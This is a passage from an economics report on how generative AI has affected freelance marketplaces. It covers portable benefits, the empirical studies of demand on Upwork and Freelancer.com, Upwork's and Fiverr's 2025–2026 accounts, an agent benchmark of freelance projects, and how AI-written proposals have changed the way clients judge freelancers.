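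Voluntary schemes have been less generous. In a 2024 pilot in Pennsylvania, DoorDash paid 4 per cent of eligible couriers' earnings before tips into a savings account. At that rate, a designer who billed $69,000 would receive $2,760, while the health insurance in the earlier pay example cost $7,000. Her clients would have to contribute a little over 10 per cent to cover the insurance, and some would then offer her a lower rate. The German levy could also lower freelancers' rates. Critics of portable benefits fear that companies will offer a small account to avoid the larger cost of employing people, a concern similar to the argument that contracting out mostly moves costs onto workers.

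Health insurance that isn't tied to a job can also cost more, because healthy people have less reason to buy it. Suppose 100 freelancers could join a health plan. Twenty will each need $20,000 of care a year, and the other 80 will each need $3,000. If everyone joins, the plan costs $6,400 per person. If half of the healthy freelancers decide that is too much, the cost rises to about $8,700, which gives the remaining healthy members more reason to leave. An employer avoids much of this problem by enrolling nearly everyone it hires, whatever their health.

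After the Netherlands ended compulsory disability insurance for the self-employed in 2004, only about a fifth of them bought private cover.

Health insurance and pensions can be separated from jobs, at least where the law makes everyone contribute. The case for separating steady income from jobs is weaker. A firm can pay an employee through a quiet month partly because it can give her other work to do. A fund that paid freelancers during quiet months would need some way to tell whether they couldn't find work or had chosen not to work, and it would lose money quickly if AI reduced demand for a whole occupation.

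### Employment through a marketplace

An employer of record signs the employment contract, runs the payroll, withholds tax and pays the employer's social contributions, then bills the client for these costs plus a fee. The client still picks the worker and directs her. Companies often use an employer of record to hire someone in a country where they have no office.

Upwork has been entering this business by buying other companies. In August 2025, the law firm Freshfields (2025) announced that it had advised Ascen, an employer of record, on its sale to Lifted, Upwork's subsidiary for large companies. When Upwork (2026) announced the WorkMotion purchase in November 2026, it told investors that clients' uptake of direct employment was strong and that it expected spending through Lifted to grow by more than 30 per cent that year. But that forecast includes WorkMotion as well as spending on independent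 contractors and other temporary staff, so it doesn't show how fast the employment service itself is growing.

One of the largest skill marketplaces has spent money to become an employer, which seems at first to count against the forecast that freelance networks will replace jobs. It probably did so because some clients want to direct a person's work for months at a time. In many countries, that makes the person an employee, whatever the contract says. A client that treats her as a contractor anyway may later owe back pay and taxes.

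Employment of this kind is still much less secure than a regular job. Suppose a company in Ohio hires a data analyst through Upwork as an employee for nine months. During that time, she has minimum wage protection, and her employer pays its half of her payroll tax and contributes to unemployment insurance. Afterward, she can normally claim unemployment benefits, which a freelancer can't. But the company doesn't have to find her more work, and she may have to look for her next client as a freelancer would.

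Whether this makes workers more secure depends on what kind of work they would otherwise have had. An analyst who used to freelance gains several protections but gives up some control over how she works. An analyst who would have had a permanent job at the same company keeps those protections but can no longer expect the job to continue.

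## What AI has done to demand for freelance work

After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, economists soon compared how different kinds of freelance work fared. They broadly agree that demand fell for writing and translation, but disagree about programming. Their estimates of the losses range from 2 to 50 per cent, partly because they measured different things.

Most of their data stop in 2023. The best record for later years is the marketplaces' own accounts. Upwork's show that its clients spent about 10 per cent less in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

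### How the comparisons work

A fall in copyediting jobs after November 2022 could have many causes, so most of the researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected group over the same period.

Suppose clients posted 1,000 copyediting jobs a month before ChatGPT and 700 a month after it, while video-editing jobs fell from 1,000 to 900. If copyediting jobs would have fallen by the same amount without ChatGPT, clients would have posted 900 a month. The estimated effect of ChatGPT is therefore a loss of 200 copyediting jobs a month, or 22 per cent of 900.

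The estimate is wrong if demand for the two kinds of work would have diverged even without AI. Freelance platforms boomed during the pandemic, and shops that rushed online may have bought a lot of copy and few videos. Demand for copyediting would then have fallen further than demand for video work as the boom ended. Researchers check whether demand for the two moved together before ChatGPT, though that can't prove it would have kept doing so.

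Clients may also leave a platform because it raised its fees or a rival made a better offer. Comparing job categories cancels out this loss if every category loses the same share of clients. But if small firms leave, and they buy most of the copyediting, the drop in copyediting work looks like an effect of ChatGPT.

ChatGPT can also affect video editing, the comparison group. A client who saves $300 on copy might spend it on a video. If such savings produced 50 extra video jobs a month, video editing would have fallen only to 950 jobs, and the estimate would rise to 26 per cent even though ChatGPT had removed no more copyediting jobs. Copyeditors who lose work may also bid for video jobs and push down pay there, which would make the gap in earnings between the two groups look too small.

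### The first months after ChatGPT

In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) studied freelancers on Upwork. Their summary for Brookings describes copyeditors and proofreaders as exposed to ChatGPT, and graphic designers as exposed to the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. They expected these early tools to have little or no effect on administrative work, data entry and video editing.

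After ChatGPT's release, freelancers who offered text services exposed to it won about 2 per cent fewer new contracts a month, and their monthly earnings on Upwork fell by about 5 per cent. So they probably earned about 3 per cent less per contract. The data cover only the first six to eight months after the release, and the losses were still growing at the end of that period.

Image generators came out in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and Hui and colleagues found that freelancers exposed to them had losses of the same size as those exposed to ChatGPT. This is good evidence against the pandemic explanation, because the end of the boom would have had to hit designers just after the image generators launched and copyeditors just after ChatGPT did.

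Among freelancers in the same occupation, those with better feedback and longer contract histories lost more contracts and income than the rest. Hui and colleagues suspect that AI let weaker freelancers produce work of similar quality, so clients saw less reason to pay extra for a strong record.

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) found a much larger effect in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, a study of about 1.4 million job posts on a large global platform from July 2021 to July 2023. After ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding, which they classed as easy to automate, fell by 21 per cent compared with posts for work that needs more manual effort. Posts for writing fell the most. After the image generators came out, posts for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17 per cent.

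A 21 per cent fall in posts is compatible with a 2 per cent fall in contracts. Hui and colleagues counted everything a freelancer earned on Upwork, so a copyeditor who replaced lost copyediting with advertising work would show little or no loss. Many posts also never lead to a hire, so contracts would fall by less than posts if the clients who stopped posting were mostly undecided about hiring. The fall in posts is therefore a better guide to demand for a type of work, while the fall in contracts better reflects how the freelancers who had been doing that work fared.

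### More bidders for each job

Freelancers also suffer if clients leave faster than competing freelancers do. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examines every job post, bid and completed transaction on a leading platform from September 2021 to August 2023. It groups similar jobs into submarkets and uses an existing index of AI exposure to identify those ChatGPT was likely to affect.

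Clients posted fewer jobs in the exposed submarkets. Some freelancers stopped bidding there, but bids fell by a smaller percentage than jobs, so the average number of bids per job rose. If jobs fall by 20 per cent and bids by 10 per cent, for instance, each job attracts 12.5 per cent more bids on average, and each bid is about 11 per cent less likely to win.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why freelancers stay in a shrinking market. Some work on the platform roughly full time and have no obvious alternative. Others use AI to finish jobs faster, which makes each job worth more to them, so they can tolerate losing more bids.

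The number of bidders held up best in programming. ChatGPT made it easier for people without much training to write code, and programming jobs on the platform paid an average of $344.75, against $239.05 for other jobs. To separate this from ordinary changes in demand, the researchers added a third comparison, between programming and the other exposed submarkets. They then followed individual freelancers. Those who had bid for the most exposed work moved furthest towards programming.

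Freelancers with better ratings and more revenue per bid made this move most often. This fits the losses Hui and colleagues found among experienced freelancers, who may have lost more in their old line of work but also had a better chance of finding another. According to Liu and colleagues, those who switched earned more as a result. But many of them were already unusually successful, so an average copyeditor who took up programming might have gained less.

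### Translators and web developers

Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023) argue in *AI and Jobs* that AI helps some freelancers and harms others because each occupation has an inflection point. Every improvement in AI benefits the people in an occupation until AI reaches a certain level of skill at their work, after which further improvements make them worse off.

Suppose a translator charges $400 for a manual that takes her 10 hours, or $40 an hour. Clients don't use AI alone because finding and fixing its mistakes would cost them $600. If the AI improves a little, it helps her finish in 8 hours, and she makes $50 an hour. But once fixing its mistakes costs less than $400, she has to lower her price to compete. If that cost drops to $150, she can charge no more than $150, so even if the job now takes her only 5 hours, she makes at most $30 an hour. The inflection point in this example is where fixing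 the AI's mistakes costs $400.

Qiao, Rui and Xiong argued that AI had passed this point in translation but not yet in web development. After ChatGPT's release, translators on a large online platform took on fewer jobs and earned less, while web developers took on more jobs and earned more.

The results fit the theory, but two occupations are too few to test it well, and web development might have grown for some other reason. Demirci and colleagues, however, found fewer coding posts, and Liu and colleagues found that demand fell in programming submarkets about as much as in other exposed ones. The studies use different platforms and definitions, though, and web development is only one part of programming.

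The theory also implies that gains like the web developers' can be temporary. In 2023 AI could help build a website but could rarely deliver a finished one. If AI agents can now build a site that satisfies a small business, web developers who build simple sites may have passed their inflection point.

### Short jobs fell most

Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and Losers of Generative AI*, divided job posts on a leading platform into 116 narrow skill groups. They used the language model GPT-4o to classify each group as work that AI could replace, could complement or would not affect.

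Demand for replaceable skills such as writing and translation fell 20 to 50 per cent below its expected trend, and jobs lasting one to three weeks fell the most. That fits the make-or-buy rule, because a client with a small job spends a lot on choosing and briefing a freelancer relative to the value of the work, and can save nearly all of that expense by using AI.

Among freelancers whose work AI could complement, demand rose for some specialists, such as machine learning programmers, but demand for novices fell in this group too. Beginners who competed mainly on price now had to compete with AI, which was even cheaper.

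One weakness is that GPT-4o sorted the skills after ChatGPT's release. Its training data probably included news about translators losing work to ChatGPT, which may be partly why it called translation replaceable. That would tend to exaggerate the gap between the groups. The bias is unlikely to explain the whole result, though, because Liu and colleagues also found falling demand using an index based on what language models can do.

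All of these studies measure differences between kinds of work, so they can't show whether a marketplace shrank overall. The marketplace that Raj, Yiu and Seamans studied did not shrink at first. The method has also become harder to use because it needs a comparison group of work that AI barely affects, and data entry no longer qualifies.

### Upwork's accounts to late 2026

In November 2025, Upwork (2025) told investors it was on a path to several years of growth. Clients' total spending, or gross services volume, had started growing again, but the growth did not last.

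| Quarter | Gross services volume | Change on the year | Revenue | Active clients | Yearly spending per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $1,018 million | +1.9% | $202 million | 794,000 | $5,036 |
| Q2 2026 | $966 million | −3.6% | $192 million | 763,000 | $5,230 |
| Q3 2026 | $914 million | −10.2% | $186 million | about 717,000 | $5,418 |

The last client count, about 717,000, is an estimate from published figures. It is the past year's gross services volume divided by spending per active client. That count would be nearly 10 per cent lower than a year earlier and 16 per cent lower than the 855,000 Upwork had in September 2024.

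Small contracts account for much of the loss. In MarketBeat's *Upwork Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief executive Hayden Brown says that AI was replacing simple tasks faster than before and thereby reducing contracts of $500 or less. By the third quarter, according to Upwork, the average contract was worth 9 per cent more than a year earlier. If total spending fell by 10 per cent at the same time, clients must have signed roughly 18 per cent fewer contracts.

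Average spending per client can rise without any client spending more, so the increase that Upwork presents as a sign of strength may not be one. For example, eight contracts worth $300 each and two worth $5,000 each total $12,400 and average $1,240. If four of the $300 contracts disappear, the total falls by about 10 per cent and the average rises by about half.

Brown told analysts in August that projects were getting bigger, citing a record average of 100 hours per hourly contract. Losing short contracts would also raise that average, but the number of contracts worth $100,000 or more rose by 7 per cent in the third quarter, which is better evidence. Upwork has therefore gained some large projects while losing many more small ones.

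Upwork cut its revenue forecast twice in 2026, first in May, to between $760 million and $790 million. In August it cut the forecast again, to between $730 million and $750 million (Upwork, 2026), and its shares fell by about 20 per cent in after-hours trading, as PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* reports.

Upwork's third-quarter revenue was higher than that forecast implied but still 8 per cent lower than a year earlier. According to FinancialContent's *Upwork’s (NASDAQ:UPWK) Q3 2026 sales beat estimates, stock jumps 14.7%* (2026), Upwork expects revenue to fall 12.8 per cent in the fourth quarter, to about $173 million. That would bring revenue for the year to about $746 million, roughly 5 per cent below 2025.

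### Fiverr's missing buyers

Fiverr, where projects are typically much smaller, was losing customers earlier. TipRanks reports that Fiverr had 3.3 million active buyers in September 2025, down 11.7 per cent from 3.7 million a year before. Average annual spending per buyer rose 11.7 per cent, from $295 to $330. Multiplying buyers by average spending gives a total of about $1.09 billion in both years, so fewer people were buying roughly the same amount of work.

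A marketplace company's revenue can rise while demand for the freelancers on it stays flat. Fiverr's revenue grew by 10.1 per cent in 2025, to $430.9 million, but spending on its marketplace was about flat over the year to September. Most of the growth therefore probably came from elsewhere. Fiverr (2025) named additional services, which it sells alongside the marketplace, as a key driver.

Spending on Fiverr transactions above $1,000 grew by 22.8 per cent in 2025. Since total spending hardly changed, clients must have spent less on smaller transactions. Both companies were losing small customers and gaining some larger projects. They attract different clients and charge them in different ways, so the pattern is less likely to come from one company's mistakes.

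### Google, the economy and AI

Upwork blames its decline on AI, lower traffic from Google and a weak economy. All three pressures were growing at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

Google has changed its results page so that fewer searches lead people to businesses' websites. In AllMind's *Q2 2026 Upwork Inc Earnings Call* (2026), Brown says this is making it harder for Upwork to win new clients. The effect is greatest for searches that don't mention Upwork, so someone who types "logo designer" may now never reach the site. That person might still hire a designer, perhaps a local one, so Upwork can lose a client without freelancers as a whole losing a project.

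The economy also hurt demand for freelance work. Upwork's finance chief, Erica Gessert, said in May that customers had complained of tariffs, energy prices and high interest rates, and Brown said that concerns about war had slowed higher-value contracts from late February. A weak economy should reduce regular hiring as well as freelance projects.

If Google were the main cause of the decline, Upwork would mostly be short of new clients, and existing ones would keep buying the same small jobs. If the economy were the main cause, large contracts should have declined too, but the number worth $100,000 or more grew. AI should mainly remove small, simple jobs, and those are the ones that declined. But very small businesses buy many of those jobs and are also vulnerable to higher energy prices, so contract size alone can't show which cause was the main one.

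Upwork's own strategy of pursuing larger clients may have contributed. Its revenue also rose from 19.8 to 20.3 per cent of gross services volume in a year, and higher charges could drive away a client with a $200 job.

Gessert tried to measure AI's share directly. Upwork used a language model to judge which tasks AI could automate. In May it estimated that these tasks made up about 10 per cent of gross services volume, down from 11 per cent a year earlier. The estimate was consistent with results for the first half of 2026, when gross services volume fell by only $38 million, or 1.9 per cent, from a year earlier.

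Total spending on Upwork fell by $104 million in the third quarter alone, almost the value of all the work the company had considered at risk a year earlier. Spending on freelancers with AI skills grew by 55 per cent to $112 million, so spending on other freelancers fell by about $143 million, or 15 per cent. Losing every at-risk project would not explain the whole decline, so either other causes accounted for much of it or Upwork's estimate was too low.

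The estimate could easily be too low, because Upwork treats a job as insulated if AI can't do most of its tasks. If AI can do 40 per cent of a $1,000 project, the project counts as insulated, even though the client may now pay only $600 for it.

Upwork has good reason to play down AI, since investors would rather hear about a temporary slump than a permanent loss. Its managers are therefore probably right when they say that automation has accelerated. The accounts are good evidence that AI is removing small projects, but we can't tell from them how much of the 10 per cent fall it caused.

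### Giving AI agents freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures how much freelance work AI agents can do, whether or not clients are using them for it. It uses 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, in fields including architecture, animation, product design, audio and data analysis. The median project had taken a freelancer about 11.5 hours and cost about $200.

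An agent receives the brief and the files the freelancer worked from. Human evaluators then compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would find the agent's at least as good. The score is the percentage of projects that pass.

At the launch in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent. Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 per cent.

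The 41 per cent score isn't the share of the freelance market that AI can take over, because the index excludes projects that require discussion with the client, and a designer may spend much of her time finding out what a client wants. The index also counts a $50 project the same as a $5,000 one and leaves out the time a client would spend checking the result. But it contains relatively little plain writing or translation, which AI was already replacing in 2023, so the score could also understate what AI can do on a typical marketplace.

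Trying AI first can be worthwhile for a client even if it fails more often than it succeeds. Suppose a freelancer would charge $630 for a project, and hiring her and checking her work would cost another $120, for a total of $750. An attempt with AI costs $140, including the client's time. If it fails, the client hires the freelancer.

| Chance that AI succeeds | Average cost of trying AI first | Cost of going straight to a freelancer |
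|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $871 | $750 |
| 21% | $733 | $750 |
| 41.3% | $580 | $750 |

On these numbers, trying AI first saves money once it succeeds more than about 19 per cent of the time. A client in 2025 would have lost money by doing so, but one in late 2026 would save an average of $170 per project. Freelancers could therefore lose work quite suddenly when AI passes that point, even if it still fails more often than it succeeds. The calculation assumes that the client can recognise a failure, which is harder with a structural drawing than with a logo.

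Upwork's third-quarter results don't reflect the effect of Fable 5.2, which came out after the quarter ended. Clients also need time to learn which projects they can hand over to AI. The results may therefore understate how far demand for freelance work will fall.

### Have freelancers lost more than employees?

Demand for freelancers has probably fallen more than demand for employees who do similar work, at least in writing and translation up to 2024. None of the studies above measured both groups in the same way, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

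Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations to official records of their earnings and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found no significant effect on pay or hours and ruled out average effects larger than about 1 per cent. By then, freelance posts for writing and translation had fallen by at least 20 per cent in Teutloff and colleagues' data.

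Some employees have lost out, especially young ones. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a study of American payroll records, found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. On Upwork, by contrast, experienced freelancers were hit hardest. This is some evidence that a regular job protects experienced people more than a good freelance record does.

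Job posts respond to a change in demand faster than employment does. Suppose a publisher has 50 copyeditors on staff and normally hires 10 a year to replace those who leave. If it hires only 5 one year, its job advertisements fall by half while its staff falls by 10 per cent. If it keeps hiring at the lower rate, its staff will go on shrinking for years. Freelance posts are more like the advertisements, so comparing them with employment exaggerates the difference between freelancers and employees.

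The comparison is even weaker for programming, where the freelance studies disagree. It is also weaker for the period since 2024, because Upwork's recent losses include clients it lost through Google, and the weak economy that reduced its projects may also have reduced regular hiring.

It is also unclear where the lost projects went. In May 2026 an analyst asked Upwork's managers whether large clients would give more work to their own staff now that AI had made them more productive. Upwork's accounts can't show whether this has happened. Researchers would need to track the same firms' spending on freelancers, AI and staff in a single occupation, and see whether spending on AI or staff rose as the freelance projects disappeared.

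## How clients choose freelancers when everyone has AI

A client on a skill marketplace usually picks among strangers, so it needs a way to tell who will do the job well. Suppose two designers bid for a small website. Ana asks for $200 and has a 90 per cent chance of delivering something usable, while Ben asks for $150 and has a 60 per cent chance. If a failure costs the client $400 in delay and repairs, hiring Ana costs $240 on average and hiring Ben costs $310. A client that can't tell them apart might assume each has a 75 per cent chance of success. It would then hire Ben because he is cheaper, which would cost it $70 more on average than hiring Ana.

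If many clients make this mistake, designers like Ana win less work and may leave, and clients then have even less reason to pay more than the lowest bid. Marketplaces rely on ratings, work histories and written proposals to prevent this. AI could undermine these signals by making Ben look as good as Ana, though it could also make him nearly as good as she is.

### The first rating

A newcomer can't get a rating until a client hires her. That client takes a risk and spends time explaining the job, but if the newcomer turns out to be good, much of the benefit goes to her and to later clients. Clients therefore try too few newcomers. A newcomer could make up for the risk by charging less, but few do. *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets* (Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu, 2025) surveyed newcomers and found two likely reasons: they think clients take a low price as a sign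 of poor work, and they are unsure of their own ability.

Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, measured how much a first job is worth. She ran her experiment in 2010 on oDesk, a marketplace that later became part of Upwork. She invited data-entry workers who charged $3 an hour or less to apply for a ten-hour job copying census records from a PDF into a spreadsheet. Of the 3,767 who applied at that rate, she hired 952 at random and rated their work publicly. Over the next two months, getting the job roughly tripled the oDesk earnings of inexperienced workers.

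The rating seems to have mattered more than the practice, because Pallais found that the workers' prospects improved only once her evaluations became public. Half of those she hired got the vague praise that was normal on oDesk. In the other half, workers who scored at least four out of five got a comment on their speed, accuracy and punctuality. The detailed comments raised earnings further on average, but hurt workers whose results were poor. Clients could learn much less from ordinary ratings, because 64 per cent of low-wage data-entry workers already had a perfect score.

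In the job categories where Pallais hired most heavily, total employment rose compared with other categories, while average wages fell. This suggests that the people she hired did not simply take work from others. Pallais estimated that the benefits exceeded the cost of the experiment, even though nobody used the spreadsheets the workers produced.

Some newcomers got around the problem by joining an agency, a small group of freelancers that an established member usually coordinates for a share of the others' earnings. Stanton and Thomas (2016), in *Landing the first job*, found that agency members were much more likely than similar independent freelancers to find work at the start of their careers, and they earned more. The advantage shrank once good independent freelancers had received ratings. According to Stanton's 2011 summary of the research, the advantage came from clients' trust rather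 than higher productivity. Clients could rely on an agency's choice of members because the members shared a background offline, and this helped highly skilled people in developing countries most.

### Proposals that anyone can write

A newcomer without ratings or an agency could at least write a good proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies what a good proposal was worth on Freelancer.com, a marketplace similar to Upwork. The data cover about 61,000 coding projects with budgets of $30 to $250, and 2.7 million applications, from January 2021 to July 2024.

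A language model marked each proposal on nine criteria, such as whether the freelancer had clearly read the job post and understood how complex the task was. Signs of tailoring counted double. A proposal almost identical to another by the same freelancer got no marks for tailoring.

Before ChatGPT, improving a proposal by one standard deviation helped a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting her bid by about $26. Clients had good reason to value a strong proposal, because people who spent longer on an application wrote better proposals and were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Economists call such a proposal a costly signal. Most applications took under two minutes, but freelancers who were careless or wrong for the job were less likely to make even that effort.

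In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave paying members a tool that wrote proposals for them. By 2024, proposals from this tool scored an average of 11.9 out of 18, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. The same one-standard-deviation improvement in score was now worth about $15, and a better proposal no longer predicted a five-star result. The average job also attracted 63 applications, up from 29. Reading them all at a minute each would take over an hour, for a job that paid about $110.

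To estimate who gains and who loses, Galdin and Silbert modelled the market before ChatGPT and then removed written proposals from the model. Clients in the model then hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Average pay fell by 5 per cent. Able freelancers couldn't easily cut their prices to win back work, because they were estimated to have higher costs on average. Clients were almost as well off as before, since lower pay made up for worse work.

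The simulation describes an extreme case in which clients learn nothing from proposals. In 2024 clients still gave proposals some weight, so the actual losses were probably smaller. But clients in the model could already use reputation and other visible facts about each freelancer, and these explained only about 3 per cent of the estimated differences in ability.

### Turning to work histories

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same proposal-writing tool over a shorter period, using 5.8 million bids for web programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023. They measured tailoring by how closely the keywords in a proposal matched those in the job post. Only members on certain plans had the tool, so the researchers could compare members with and without it. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.3 standard deviations. Members who had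 previously written the most generic proposals benefited most from access to it.

After the AI tool launched, the link between a tailored proposal and a callback, meaning a private message from the client, weakened by 52 per cent. It weakened by 36 per cent for proposals written without the tool. Clients couldn't see who had used it, so freelancers who still wrote their own proposals benefited less from tailoring them. Clients who had hired before discounted tailoring more than those who hadn't.

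Clients relied more on reputation instead. Cui and colleagues found that the link between callbacks and a freelancer's reputation score, which summarises her past work and reviews on the site, grew by 22 per cent, while the score's link with job offers hardly changed. The shift is larger in Galdin and Silbert's data. A reputation score one standard deviation higher was worth as much as a $28 cut in the bid before ChatGPT, and a $46 cut in 2024.

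This puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Freelancer.com also uses the reputation score to rank applications, so when the number of applications doubles, a newcomer's application appears further down the list. The share of applications from people who had never been hired on the site rose from 12.5 per cent before ChatGPT to 20.7 per cent afterwards.

### What predicts who gets work on Upwork

*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) found that a good track record did not become more valuable everywhere on Upwork. It should have if AI had only made proposals less useful. The study followed 49,610 freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Everyone in the sample had won at least one contract in 2022 and still had a searchable profile in March 2026.

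Siddiq and Zhang sorted what clients see into four groups:

- self-presentation, such as a freelancer's title, description and list of skills
- credentials, such as education, past jobs and a portfolio
- reputation, such as ratings, badges and comments from earlier clients
- price, meaning the hourly rate on the profile

They used a language model to turn the text into numbers that represent its meaning, so they didn't have to decide in advance which degrees or skills mattered. They then trained a statistical model for each quarter to predict how many contracts each freelancer would win.

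Siddiq and Zhang used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to measure how much each group contributed to a prediction. In a simplified case with only two groups, price and reputation, the average freelancer wins 2 contracts a quarter. For one translator, the model predicts 3 contracts from her price alone, 5 from her reputation alone and 7 from both. Reputation adds 3 contracts if it comes first and 4 if it comes after price, so its Shapley value is the average, 3.5. Price adds 1 or 2, for an average of 1.5. Together they account for the 5 contracts that separate her from the average freelancer. The study had four groups, so Siddiq and Zhang had to fit 16 models to cover every combination.

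The study then used difference-in-differences to compare how occupations with high and low AI exposure changed after ChatGPT's release. Translation had the highest exposure, while photography and music production had almost none.

| Most exposed work compared with unexposed work | Whole period since ChatGPT | Last year of data |
|---|---|---|
| Total demand | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Contribution of self-presentation, credentials and reputation | −7.8% | −10.1% |
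| Contribution of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |

Over the whole period, the losses were 2.8 per cent for self-presentation, 2.4 per cent for credentials and 2.9 per cent for reputation. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI* explains the 7.8 per cent as a fall in how important these signals were for predicting who got hired. More precisely, the figure measures how much the change in the signals' contribution lowered predicted demand.

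Much of that fall occurs because the contributions have to add up to predicted demand, so when demand for translators falls, some contributions must fall too. A profile also shows what kind of work a person does, so the model may partly have learned that translators were winning fewer contracts. The rise in price is more informative because it goes against the general decline.

Siddiq and Zhang also tested more directly whether clients had begun to treat freelancers as interchangeable. In the most exposed work, demand for freelancers with strong profiles fell by 6.2 per cent relative to demand for those with weak ones, and by 10.3 per cent in the last year. Demand for expensive freelancers fell by 3.2 per cent relative to demand for cheap ones, which could easily be chance, and by 7.9 per cent in the last year. If clients had been using a high price as a sign of quality, demand should have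 moved towards expensive freelancers.

In the earlier example, AI may have raised Ben's chance of success to 85 per cent and Ana's to 95 per cent. Hiring Ben would then cost $210 on average and hiring Ana $220, so the client would be right to choose Ben.

The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. When Siddiq and Zhang randomly shuffled the exposure scores among occupations, 17 per cent of the shuffles produced a last-year loss for strong profiles at least as large as the one they had observed, and 12 per cent produced at least as large a shift to cheaper freelancers. Only 0.5 per cent produced both. They also had no data on proposals or on people who had closed their accounts. The exposure scores cover only language models, so graphic design counts as unexposed even though image generators had reduced demand for it.

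### Does reputation matter more or less?

The findings from Freelancer.com and Upwork seem to contradict each other, but they measure different things.

| | Cui and colleagues | Galdin and Silbert | Siddiq and Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | Freelancer.com | Freelancer.com | Upwork |
| Data end in | September 2023 | July 2024 | March 2026 |
| Work | Web programming, internet marketing | Coding | All categories |
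| Outcome | Success of each bid | Success of each bid | Contracts per freelancer |
| Role of reputation | Larger for callbacks, same for offers | Larger | Smaller in exposed work |
| Role of price | About the same | About the same | Larger in exposed work |

A good reputation can help a freelancer more with each bid and still bring her less work if there are fewer jobs to bid for. Suppose a translator with excellent reviews used to bid for 50 jobs a quarter and win 10 per cent of them, or 5 contracts. If her reviews now help her win 12 per cent but she can find only 30 suitable jobs, she wins an average of 3.6 contracts a quarter.

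Clients may have turned to reputation at first and begun to care less about it later, at least for work that AI does well. In 2023 AI could write a persuasive proposal for a web programmer but could rarely do the whole job, so clients had good reason to look for proof that the programmer could. By 2025 AI could do much more of the work, and the changes on Upwork were largest in the last year of data. To test whether clients' priorities shifted in this way, researchers would need to follow individual bids on one marketplace from 2022 to 2026.

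### Clients who price by the speed of AI

Hasan (2026), in *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in mid-2025. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work, and 16 said it was replacing freelance work. Most of those 16 thought it would mainly replace others, such as beginners or people in another field.

A woman who does marketing and search optimisation said that when she asks clients why they have offered less, they answer, "I can do this with AI, too." The threat is enough to lower the price, even if the client never tries it. A former designer said freelancers he knew once had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than $5, but that people now charge $1 to $3. He blamed inexperienced competitors first, and then templates and AI.

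Hasan calls this an "adoption bind". Each freelancer uses AI to keep up, but once competitors and clients have it too, the price falls along with the time the job takes. But only three interviewees described pressure on prices directly, and none said their own use of AI had lowered what they charged. Most were young students whom Hasan found through personal networks and Facebook groups, so the interviews show how clients can push prices down but not how often they do.

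Rajpal warned that freelancers may also lose skills if they mostly correct AI output, which he calls deskilling. He thinks employees are less at risk because they can learn from colleagues and employer-funded training, while freelancers learn mostly through paid projects. He doesn't say how many freelancers he interviewed.

Freelancers can also use AI to learn, but they may struggle to prove what they have learned. *Upskilling with Generative AI* (Imteyaz, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) calls such skills "invisible competencies". A copywriter who has taught herself data analysis with a chatbot has no certificate, rating or past client to prove it. Rajpal co-wrote the paper, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

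### Fewer projects for beginners

Entry-level projects fell from nearly 15 per cent of job posts on Upwork in 2024 to less than 9 per cent in 2025, according to an October 2026 article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. The figures come from Vollna, an outside company that counts Upwork's job posts. By the same count, the number of entry-level projects fell by 29.3 per cent in the first half of 2026, from 106,485 to 75,268, while posts of all kinds fell by 19.1 per cent.

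About two thirds of the 2026 fall in entry-level posts therefore reflects the decline of the whole marketplace. If entry-level posts had fallen only as fast as the rest, there would have been about 86,100 of them, roughly 10,900 more than there were. The earlier drop in their share is more striking, but some of it may come from a change in labelling, because clients choose the label themselves and Upwork's software now helps them write posts. Vollna also counts posts, not hires.

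The trend is still plausible, since Upwork itself says that AI is removing its smallest contracts. Newer kinds of work may not replace those contracts for beginners. Among IT and networking job posts that involve AI, only about 4 per cent were entry-level and nearly 47 per cent were for experts.

The workers Pallais hired got their first rating from a ten-hour job copying records, which paid at most $30. A client today could probably have an AI model do the same job for less. Siddiq and Zhang found that cheaper freelancers may be winning a larger share of work exposed to AI, but a beginner still needs somebody to post a job she can get.

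### Price auctions or better evidence

Better evidence of skill helps Ana if clients can no longer see that she is more reliable than Ben, but does little for her if AI has made him almost as reliable. In coding, at least, differences between freelancers remained in 2024. Galdin and Silbert found that freelancers who spent longer on an application were still more likely to finish with five stars, but clients could no longer recognise them from their proposals.

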